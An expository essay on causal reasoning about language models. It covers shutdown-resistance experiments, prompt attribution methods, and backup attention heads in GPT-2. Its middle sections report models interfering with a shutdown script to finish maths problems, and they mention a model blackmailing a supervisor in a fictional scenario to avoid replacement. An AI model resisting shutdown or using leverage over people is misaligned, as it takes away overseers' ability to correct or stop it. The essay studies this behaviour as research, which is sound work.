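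Van Geert and de Ruiter are right that an average over pupils poorly describes any one pupil's development. The psychologist Ellen Hamaker gives the example of typing. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they are more skilled, but any one person who speeds up makes more. Similarly, a difference of 0.10 points between two groups of pupils doesn't show how a belief and a term's work affect each other in a single pupil. To find that out, researchers would have to follow individual pupils closely over time.

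The trial's main result doesn't depend on the model that van Geert and de Ruiter reject. The trial randomly assigned pupils to one of two lessons, and lower-achieving pupils in the first group had higher grades months later. This comparison requires the lessons to be separate things that a school can give or withhold, which they are, but it doesn't require each pupil to have a separate quantity called mindset. If van Geert and de Ruiter are correct, researchers should stop reading the 0.10 as the strength of a belief and be equally wary of treating "mindset × norm" as a combination of two parts. Researchers would still need to explain the difference in grades, and a process account will be more convincing if it predicts which pupils' grades will rise.

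## Why language models resisted being shut down: two explanations of one experiment

A researcher can run a language model on the same text a thousand times, then change one sentence and run it a thousand times more, whereas a school can't give the same pupil the same year twice. This makes it fairly easy to find out whether the sentence made a difference, but it is harder to know what to conclude about the model from that difference. Researchers have disagreed about this for models that resisted being shut down.

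Language models produce text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already produced (Walker and Ewetz, 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*). The *prompt* is the whole text that a model responds to. It can include the user's message, documents, messages from other software, and a *system prompt* containing the developers' standing instructions. The same model can produce different text from the same prompt because software usually picks each token partly at random. Researchers therefore report how often a model does something, as they would for a strain of mice in a particular cage.

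### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They did the work at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that had published early results in 2025. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told it that its next request would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

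The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. The researchers then added instructions to allow the shutdown, in several wordings. The table gives the rates of resistance that Thorstad reports:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
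| It takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | – | – | 2% |

A plain instruction almost eliminated resistance in GPT-5 and o3 but lowered it by only about 20 points in Grok 4. Spelling out the conflict with the task made little further difference to Grok 4, but the most emphatic wording made a very large difference. The effect of the wording depends on the model, just as the effect of a better cage depended on the strain of rat.

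Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers use the system prompt for rules they want the model to follow whatever the user asks. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. That is well above the 72% in the table, probably because the table's instructions were in the user's message.

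### Gemini and the clearer instruction

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar experiment in 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the prompt contained two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. They changed the prompt in stages, with 1,000 trials for each version:

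| Situation | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Problems unfinished, no instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Problems unfinished, told in advance to allow it | 84% |
| Problems unfinished, told that allowing it comes first and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but also told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Answers already submitted, no clearer instruction | 100% |

In the first four rows, "complied" means that Gemini requested the next problem immediately after the notice. This is much stricter than Palisade's measure, because a model that first tried to hand in its answers early would count as not complying. So the 7% does not mean that Gemini defeated the shutdown in the other 93% of trials.

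The two clearest prompts also worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials with either prompt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

They also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When it had been told to allow the shutdown but did not comply at once, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping the work already done. In 89% of these cases it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge, compared with 33% of the non-compliant cases without the instruction. If Gemini treated the notice as part of the challenge, its response is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real shutdown.

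Palisade's clearer wordings had reduced resistance but had not ended it in every model. When the DeepMind team tried those wordings in its version of the experiment, they again worked less well than the DeepMind team's own wording. Both teams therefore had evidence that small changes in wording could have large effects. But zero cases of resistance in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the DeepMind team did not claim that its instructions would work in every setting.

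### What the two teams agree on

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive. It thought that a tendency to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour, and reported that Nanda agreed. A model can avoid shutdown for this reason even if its survival matters only as a means of finishing the task. This is an old idea in AI safety. As Thorstad explains, the argument from *instrumental convergence* holds that systems with very different goals can all have a reason to preserve themselves, because they usually can't achieve those goals once shut down.

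The teams still disagreed about how much can be concluded from a successful prompt. Palisade said that some of the models it tested still resisted shutdown when told that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction. More importantly, it argued that there are so many possible prompts that anyone who searches can find one that removes a particular behaviour. It should be harder to find a prompt that produces a behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid, but Palisade said it had found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

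A striking result that appears on the second attempt is more likely to be common than one that appears after 10,000 attempts. But readers have to rely on the researchers' account of their search, and a quick discovery doesn't show which part of the prompt mattered. Palisade accepted that demonstrating a behaviour is not enough to explain it.

The DeepMind team also conceded that the models might have a mild preference for self-preservation. It considered the original finding a legitimate concern because nobody can write instructions that cover every situation. A model that misreads its instructions could do serious damage even without a goal of its own.

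Thorstad urges caution in generalising from the experiments. They used one task in which nothing harmful happened if the model continued, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when the user's message included an instruction. However, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most trials without an instruction, and a user with ordinary maths problems would hardly think to add one.

### What a change of wording can show

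Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers removed the ambiguity from the instructions. The old wording therefore passes the but-for test, because these models would have complied if the instructions had been clearer and everything else had stayed the same. The evidence is strong because the researchers changed the prompt and ran the same models again.

The models' dispositions could still have played a part, just as a wire can be faulty even if a sprinkler keeps it from burning down the house. The same prompt led to resistance in some models and not in others, so the wording alone was not sufficient. Something about each model, presumably a result of its training, must also have mattered.

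The two explanations partly answer different questions. One question is why Grok 4 resisted under one wording and hardly ever under another. The wording must explain this, since the model was the same. The other question is why Grok 4 resisted after an instruction that GPT-5 always obeyed, which a difference between the models must explain. Someone who says the cause was "ambiguity, not the model" is answering only the first question without saying so.

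The result is evidence against Gemini having a strong drive to survive that could override clear instructions. If it had one, we would expect at least a few cases of resistance in 1,000 trials, particularly when the prompt said that a newer model would replace it. The result can't distinguish a weak drive that always gives way to clear instructions from no drive at all, because neither would produce any resistance.

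The trials in which Gemini had already submitted its answers are better evidence on this question. After the task is complete, a tendency to complete tasks should no longer cause resistance, but a drive to survive still should. Gemini complied every time, even without the clearer instruction, as did o3 and o4-mini. The resistance therefore required both an ambiguous instruction and an unfinished task.

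In a different experiment, Anthropic put its Claude 4 model in a fictional company where, as Thorstad recounts, it blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their only conflict with the company was the threat of replacement. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way, including how the shutdown comes about and what the models can do, so Gemini's compliance after finishing some maths problems is not evidence about how it would act in the fictional company.

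"Ambiguity" may also be the wrong word for what the DeepMind team removed. The team rewrote the prompt to specify which instruction took priority, to state this more forcefully and to tell the model to keep requesting problems. Eronen calls this kind of intervention fat-handed, because it changes several things at once. The extra detail may have mattered by itself, since the team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to comply.

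These models may instead correctly identify the instruction to allow shutdown but give it less weight than finishing the task. Stronger wording would then give the instruction more weight without making it clearer. The most emphatic wording in Palisade's experiment is hard to call ambiguous, yet Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials. If researchers call a wording unclear only because a model resisted, the explanation becomes circular, like the claim that a rat's stimulated behaviour was already "prepotent".

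Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by asking people who have not seen the results to rate how clear each wording is. They could also ask the model, in a separate run, which instruction takes priority. If it correctly names the shutdown instruction but resists shutdown when given the same prompt in the experiment, ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Scoring the sentences in a prompt

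The two teams varied parts of the prompt that they had hypotheses about. Someone with a long prompt and no hypothesis needs another way to find the sentences that mattered. An *attribution method* scores inputs, internal components or training examples by how much they contributed to what a model did. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for the documents and other material that a user supplies with a question. The method is meant to identify the sentences that led the model to make a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence should still get a high score.

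The method has five steps:

1. Divide the material into parts, usually sentences, and choose a statement from the model's answer.
2. Make a set of shortened prompts by keeping or removing each sentence at random, with an equal chance of either.
3. For each shortened prompt, calculate the probability *p* that the model would produce the same statement.
4. Convert each probability to log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but log odds have no limits, so they are easier to fit with a sum.
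5. Find the weights that best predict the log odds, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

The fitted model is

log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is not, and so on. The weight w₁ is the first sentence's score, and b is a constant.

In one example, Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite found the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer with only 32 shortened prompts. So few were enough because most of the sentences made no difference. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

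Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less probable the original statement became. With 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite did at least as well as the simpler methods they compared it with, including one based on the model's *attention weights*, internal numbers that control how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In another test, they hid an instruction in a document to override the model's answer, and ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

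These are good results for finding a sentence that matters. However, the formula assumes that the sentences' effects add up on the log-odds scale, which was nearly true of the two important sentences in the Antarctica example.

### Two documents with the same score

Suppose a user gives a model two documents, A and B, and asks when a bridge opened. In one case, each document gives the year as 1931. In another, A says that the bridge opened in the same year as the town hall, and B says that the town hall opened in 1931. Assume that the model answers "1931" with a probability of 95% when it has enough information and 5% when it doesn't:

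| Documents in the prompt | Either suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| A only | 95% | 5% |
| B only | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |

In log odds, 95% is about 2.94 and 5% is about −2.94. If we fit the formula to these four prompts and ignore the penalty, A's score is the average log odds with A minus the average without it:

either suffices: 2.94 − 0 = 2.94

both are needed: 0 − (−2.94) = 2.94

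The same calculation gives B the same score, and the Shapley value would also give each document that score. The scores are identical in the two cases, but deleting document A makes no difference in the first and lowers the probability of the answer from 95% to 5% in the second. The fitted formula is wrong about both, predicting a fall from 99% to 81% in the first case and from 81% to 19% in the second.

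Removing one document at a time does distinguish the two cases, but it has the same problem as the but-for test with the burning barn. When either document suffices, both score zero, even though the model would not have known the year if both were removed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a related problem with ranking inputs. When two inputs are collinear, meaning they vary together, choosing which to rank first amounts to a coin toss.

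Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when several sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside some of the shortened prompts and checking whether the scores predict their results. One of their measures is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. In the bridge example it is 0.82 in both cases. A user might reasonably take this for a good fit, and could not tell from it which case applied.

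A term for the pair solves the problem here:

log odds = b + w₁A + w₂B + w₃AB

If either document suffices, w₁ and w₂ are both 5.89 and w₃ is −5.89, because the second document adds nothing to the first. If both are needed, w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is 5.89. The sign of the interaction term, w₃, distinguishes the two cases, but a long prompt has too many such terms to include them all. The 98 sentences about Antarctica form 4,753 pairs, and groups of three would add many more terms.

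With only two inputs, researchers can simply test every combination. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models that accept both text and images. They compared each model's answer from both inputs with its answers from the text alone and the image alone. They also asked the model what it would have answered from each alone, and worked out from this which inputs it claimed were enough:

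| Task and result | Claimed by the models | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres: neither the plot summary nor the poster alone gave the same answer | 14.3% | 38% |
| Film genres: only the plot summary gave the same answer | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| A graph problem shown in two forms: either form gave the same answer | 88.3% | 54.6% |

Both forms of the graph problem contained the same information, so either should have been enough. But the models gave the same answer from both forms only a little more than half the time. Researchers therefore can't establish how a model uses its inputs by examining the inputs alone.

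The models also underestimated how much a missing input would change their answers. In the film task, restoring it changed a median of 70.1% of answers, but the models' median prediction was below 10%. The prompt may have lowered the predictions, because it included a remark that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this remark for two of the models, the median predicted change in the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The actual change was still larger than predicted in most of their tests with other wordings.

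There is reason to be careful with Gemini's written reasoning about the shutdown, because a model can give a plausible account of what its answer depends on that doesn't match what happens when someone changes its inputs. The trials in which Gemini had already finished its task are better evidence for the claim that it was trying to finish.

### Tracing influence through a chain of reasoning

ContextCite can also miss a source's influence when it passes through text the model has already written. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth as 1990, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When the model writes the second sentence, the year is already in the first. Removing the document from the prompt while keeping the first sentence may therefore not change the second, even though the age ultimately came from the document.

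The problem is larger for models that write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Walker and Ewetz address it with a method called CAGE. For each piece of text the model generates, they score how much each earlier piece influenced it, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and add up the results.

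To see how this works, suppose that the sentence about the man's age gets 0.8 of its influence from the sentence about his birth and 0.2 directly from the user's question. Suppose also that the sentence about his birth gets 0.9 from the document and 0.1 from the question. Then

document: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

question: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

A method that counted only direct influence would have attributed nothing to the document. CAGE improved the attributions by 40% on average, and by up to 134%, on three sets of tasks with four Llama and Qwen models.

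But replacing negative scores with zeros can hide what a safety researcher wants to know. If Grok 4 resists shutdown despite an instruction to allow it, the instruction has made the resistance less likely, so its influence is negative. CAGE would record that influence as zero, as it would for an irrelevant sentence. Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because carrying them through the graph makes the results unstable. They also assume that influence passes linearly along the paths, so CAGE is no better than ContextCite at distinguishing cases where either of two sentences suffices from cases where both are needed.

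Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how the steps in a chain of thought affect one another. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one part of the text at a time, leaves the rest unchanged and measures how probable each later step is. It then fits a linear formula for each step. They tested it on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. On school mathematics problems, it predicted the effects of removing steps up to 15–30% better than an earlier method, Thought Anchors, depending on the model. A version that needs more computation also removes some pairs of steps, but it still fits a linear formula. Wei and colleagues note that a formula with logical combinations of steps could replace the linear one.

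AttriCoT explains one particular chain, with every later step held fixed. Other researchers remove a step and let the model write the rest again, which takes much more computation. The two procedures can give different results. A calculation that strongly affects the next line gets a high score from AttriCoT, but the model might have reached the same final answer without it. In that case, the calculation would be a but-for cause of the next line but not of the final answer.

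Researchers could apply the second procedure to the shutdown experiment by deleting the sentence in which Gemini's reasoning mentions the unfinished problems and letting the model continue from there. If Gemini then complied more often, the sentence would have contributed to the resistance. If it complied no more often, the unfinished problems could still have influenced Gemini directly through the prompt.

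### When scores do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit for methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Two widely used methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which is based on the Shapley value), meet both conditions.

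The theorems also require a moderately rich range of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who knows only the scores may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if an input changed.

An example with a single input shows why. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug from its dose. The baseline is a dose of zero with a predicted benefit of zero, and a patient takes 10 mg with a predicted benefit of 1. Any complete method must give the dose a score of 1, because there is no other input to share it with. The score is the same whether the predicted benefit rises steadily with the dose or peaks at 5 mg and is falling by 10 mg, so a doctor can't use it to work out whether 11 mg would be better.

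The theorems allow these methods to work in some cases. A doctor who knew that the benefit always rose in a straight line with the dose could work out the effect of an extra milligram from the score. In general, though, predicting from the scores requires some such assumption about the model, just as Lewontin's percentages required the assumption that the effects of genes and environment were additive.

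The theorems also don't apply directly to ContextCite. They concern inputs that can take many values, whereas ContextCite only keeps or removes each sentence, and its scores don't have to be complete. The bridge example is a separate problem with a similar source, because one number for each input can't describe everything the model might do.

An instruction can be worded in many ways. Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72% of the time when given a plain instruction to allow it, 67% with a slightly more explicit wording, and 2% with a very emphatic one. Even if a method had correctly scored the effect of the plain instruction, nobody could have predicted the other two results from that score.

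Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers decide exactly what they want to know about a model's behaviour, then run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question. Both teams in the shutdown dispute did this when they rewrote the instruction and counted the results. Repeated runs can show how a model responds to each wording tested, but predicting its response to a new wording requires some understanding of why the earlier ones worked.

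## Backup components in a language model

Researchers can change a language model's internal calculations as well as its prompt, because software lets them record any number the model calculates, replace it and run the model again. Neuroscientists don't have that much control over a brain. Yet disabling the components that normally produce an answer may hardly change the answer, because other components compensate.

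The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to find the parts of the model responsible for this answer.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in a sentence and updates the list layer by layer. An *attention head* is a component that moves information from one token's list to another's. For each token, the head assigns a weight, called attention, to that token and every earlier one. It then adds a mixture of information from these tokens to the current token's list, mostly from those with the highest weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. Each layer also has a block of artificial neurons, called an MLP, that processes each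 token's list separately.

### The heads that supply the name

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the model's success by subtracting the *logit* of the other name from that of the correct name. A logit is the score the model gives to a candidate for the next token, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

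Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output. They replaced what each head sent directly to the output with what it sent for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Doing this to any of three late heads sharply reduced the logit difference. They called these heads *name movers* because the heads attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to.

Other heads determine which name the name movers copy. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to turn the name movers' attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary". The full explanation includes 26 heads. With all the other heads disabled, these 26 still produced 87% of the original logit difference.

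To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, so that it carried no information about who was in the sentence. The logit difference fell by only 5%, leaving "Mary" nearly 30 times as probable as "John".

After the name movers were removed, other heads began to supply the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight that then had the most direct influence on the output and called them *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and one of them attended more to "John" and copied that name.

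By the but-for test, the name movers hardly matter, since the model would have answered "Mary" without them. The list of eight backups is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the whole model and their 26-head explanation differently. After removing the worst groups they found, the logit differences of the model and the explanation were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

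### Why the loss is smaller than expected

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for backups to form, though it may have encouraged them in GPT-2.

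McGrath and colleagues gave their model factual prompts and disabled whole attention layers. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. Across most layers and prompts, disabling a layer reduced the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single heads on ordinary text to look for the same effect. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost contribution that the rest of the model replaces. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

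Self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model predicted the next token better without the head. No simple rule, such as "later heads restore 70% of the lost effect", fits these results.

Some of the repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. In symbols, if S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it,

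change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor falls enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale has made up more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. This rescaling also explains why even heads in the last layer can seem to have backups, although no later head or MLP can replace them.

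### Patching in two directions

*Activation patching* means replacing one of a model's internal values with the value it takes on another input, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the output of one component, and insert it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component carried information about the landmark.

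The choice of the other prompt determines which differences the patch tests. A patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead reveal components that deal with language. Neither patch would reveal a component that does the same thing for both sentences, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

Researchers can patch in either direction. In *noising*, they start with the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and insert values from a corrupted prompt, which does not. If the behaviour stops, the original value was necessary. In *denoising*, they start with the corrupted prompt and insert values from the clean one. If the behaviour returns, restoring that value was enough.

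These can seem like two ways of running the same test, but they often disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer using A and B, which are both on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. In one model C needs both A and B (an AND gate), and in another it needs only one of them (an OR gate):

| What the researcher does | C needs both | C needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: turns A off in the clean run | The answer disappears | Nothing changes |
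| Denoising: turns A on in the corrupted run | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who used only noising would miss both A and B in the OR gate, and one who used only denoising would miss both in the AND gate. Backups create something like an OR gate, so noising tends to understate what the original heads do.

Denoising can mislead in another way. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring that neuron alone brings back the answer, but the neuron isn't enough by itself, because its saved value was calculated when the head and both words were intact. As with "necessary and sufficient" in neuroscience, each result depends on what else was in place.

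### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers studied backup causes long before researchers found backup components in language models. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another can.

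The stone-throwing case differs from the barn fire that lightning and a cigarette started together, where neither was more the cause than the other. Here we know whose stone caused the outcome, and a good definition of causation should identify that stone as the cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causality*, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind. Halpern's version, in his book *Actual Causality* (2016), lets us hold other facts as they actually were while we imagine that the candidate cause didn't happen. Billy's stone never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw doesn't count, because Suzy's stone still breaks the bottle without it, whatever else we hold fixed. The facts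 held fixed are called *witnesses*.

When both stones hit at once, witnesses don't make either throw a cause by itself, because the other stone also hit. The bottle stays intact only if both throws are removed, so under Halpern's definition the pair is the cause.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who study neural networks have adopted counterfactual tests without allowing for such cases. As with the documents about the bridge, researchers who remove two components one at a time will miss both if either alone is enough to produce the outcome. They can often find a backup by disabling the main component and repeating the test, but when two components work side by side, researchers may not know which pair to remove. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, using more varied prompts and testing components in groups.

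He also argues that each event in a chain can depend counterfactually on the one before it without the last depending on the first. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and he survives because he ducked. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because it created the danger as well as making him duck, and he would also have survived if it had stayed where it was. A method that multiplied positive influences along a path and dropped negative ones, as CAGE does with steps of reasoning, would give the boulder credit for his survival.

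Researchers can make the opposite mistake if they keep only components that affect the final output. Earlier work on a small model called Pythia 70M had found an internal feature that helped the model continue numbered lists, but did not explain how the model calculated that feature. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the feature instead of on the output. He found that the first layer detected particular numbers, the second detected sequences of numbers, and the third detected increasing sequences.

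Mueller's warning about redundancy is partly hypothetical. He says nobody had yet shown two components in a large language model to be fully redundant while both were active. Usually each adds something, so removing either has at least a small effect. He also writes that simple tests would find the main component and miss its backup. That is right if the backup is idle until needed and then makes up for only part of the loss. If it made up for all of the loss, removing the main component would have no visible effect, and the tests would miss that component too.

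### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the idea of witnesses to language models. They patch a group of heads with values from a prompt in which a third person gives the drink, so that neither Mary nor John appears twice. They also hold some later heads at the values they had in the original run, which prevents those heads from compensating. The two effects they compare are:

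plain effect = normal output − output with the group patched

effect with witnesses = normal output − output with the group patched and the witnesses held at their normal values

"Output" here means the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers. Only later components can be witnesses, because the patch cannot affect earlier ones.

For the heads that Wang and colleagues identified, the two methods give opposite rankings:

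| Effect on the logit difference | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored alone | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| With witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

We would expect the name movers' low score of 0.14 if other heads replace them. The backups' score is more surprising, because patching them roughly halves the odds of "Mary" against "John", whereas taking away Billy's throw in the story of the bottle changes nothing. The backups must have affected the output in the intact model, which fits the finding that four of them already behaved much like name movers.

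A simple example produces the same reversal. Suppose a main head normally adds 4 to the logit difference and a backup adds 2. Disabling the main head makes the backup add 5 instead of 2, while disabling the backup leaves the main head's contribution at 4.

| What the researcher measures | Main head | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from disabling one, with the other free to respond | 1 | 2 |
| Loss from disabling one, with the other held at its normal value | 4 | 2 |
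| Gain from restoring one after disabling both | 4 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 3.5 |

All four rows describe the same two heads, but the main head comes first only in the row where the researcher holds the other head at its normal value.

The two rankings of the real heads therefore serve different purposes. The plain effects show what will happen if someone disables a group of heads, because they include the other heads' responses, and by that measure the backups do matter more. Finding out which heads supplied "Mary" in the original run requires stopping the backups from taking on work they did not do in that run.

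With the witnesses fixed, the name movers are disabled but the backups behave as if they were not. The model would never enter this state by itself. The state can still be used to explain the original run, but the result is a poor predictor of what an intervention would do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the ranking with witnesses as the intuitive one. We should also expect this ranking, because Wang and colleagues had identified the name movers by their direct effect on the output, before anything could compensate. The agreement shows that holding other heads fixed works as intended, but it adds little independent evidence that the name movers are primary.

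### Searching for groups of heads

We know which fact to hold fixed in the story of the bottle, but nobody knows in advance which heads in an unfamiliar model are backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore define a score, the *witness-integrated set effect* (WISE), that averages over many draws. In each draw, they select one group of heads to patch and another to hold fixed, and the rest of the model recalculates as usual.

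Halpern's definition needs only one suitable set of witnesses, so an average measures something slightly different. The average also depends on how often each head is held fixed. In the example with two heads, the main head scores 1 if the backup is never held fixed, 4 if it always is, and 2.5 if it is held fixed half the time. The score partly reflects how the experimenter mixed the conditions, as with the light and the stimulated mice.

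GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups, far too many to test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues search for useful groups with a method called JuntaLearner:

1. Give every head an equal chance of being chosen.
2. Draw several groups of a fixed size, patch each one and measure the effect. Some later heads can be held fixed at this stage.
3. Raise the chances of heads that seem to increase the effect and lower the chances of the rest.
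4. Repeat with smaller and smaller groups.
5. Rank the heads by how consistently the updates favoured them.

Patching large groups of heads can reveal effects that appear only when a head and its backup are both patched. Patching smaller groups next helps to separate the heads that matter from those that were just in the same groups. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the standard search starts with groups of 142 and ends with groups of 7.

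Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks for each model, including the task with the names and two-digit addition. They used three measures. *Faithfulness* is how much of the behaviour remains when only the selected heads keep their normal values. *Kill* is how much disappears when the selected heads are patched. *Net* subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score. These are the averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, with more weight on results from small groups of heads:

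| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the search is barely better than testing heads one at a time. The larger gains in the first row come from choosing the best-scoring of the settings tried for each case and measure, so some of that advantage may be luck.

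The witnesses, which are the heads held fixed, contribute even less to these results. The standard settings for all three models use none. Holding all eligible heads fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large groups of heads and moving to smaller ones did improve scores compared with testing single heads throughout.

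This is less damaging to the idea of witnesses than it may appear. All three measures let the rest of the model respond after the patch, so a ranking scores well if it predicts the results of disabling heads. A correct ranking of what each head did in the original run could still score badly. But these measures can't confirm such a ranking either, and the evidence for it is mainly the reversal in GPT-2.

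The search suits large models because the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head. On the two smaller models, it was slower than testing every head. The main experiments covered only attention heads, and holding other heads fixed does not stop an MLP from compensating or prevent the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found.

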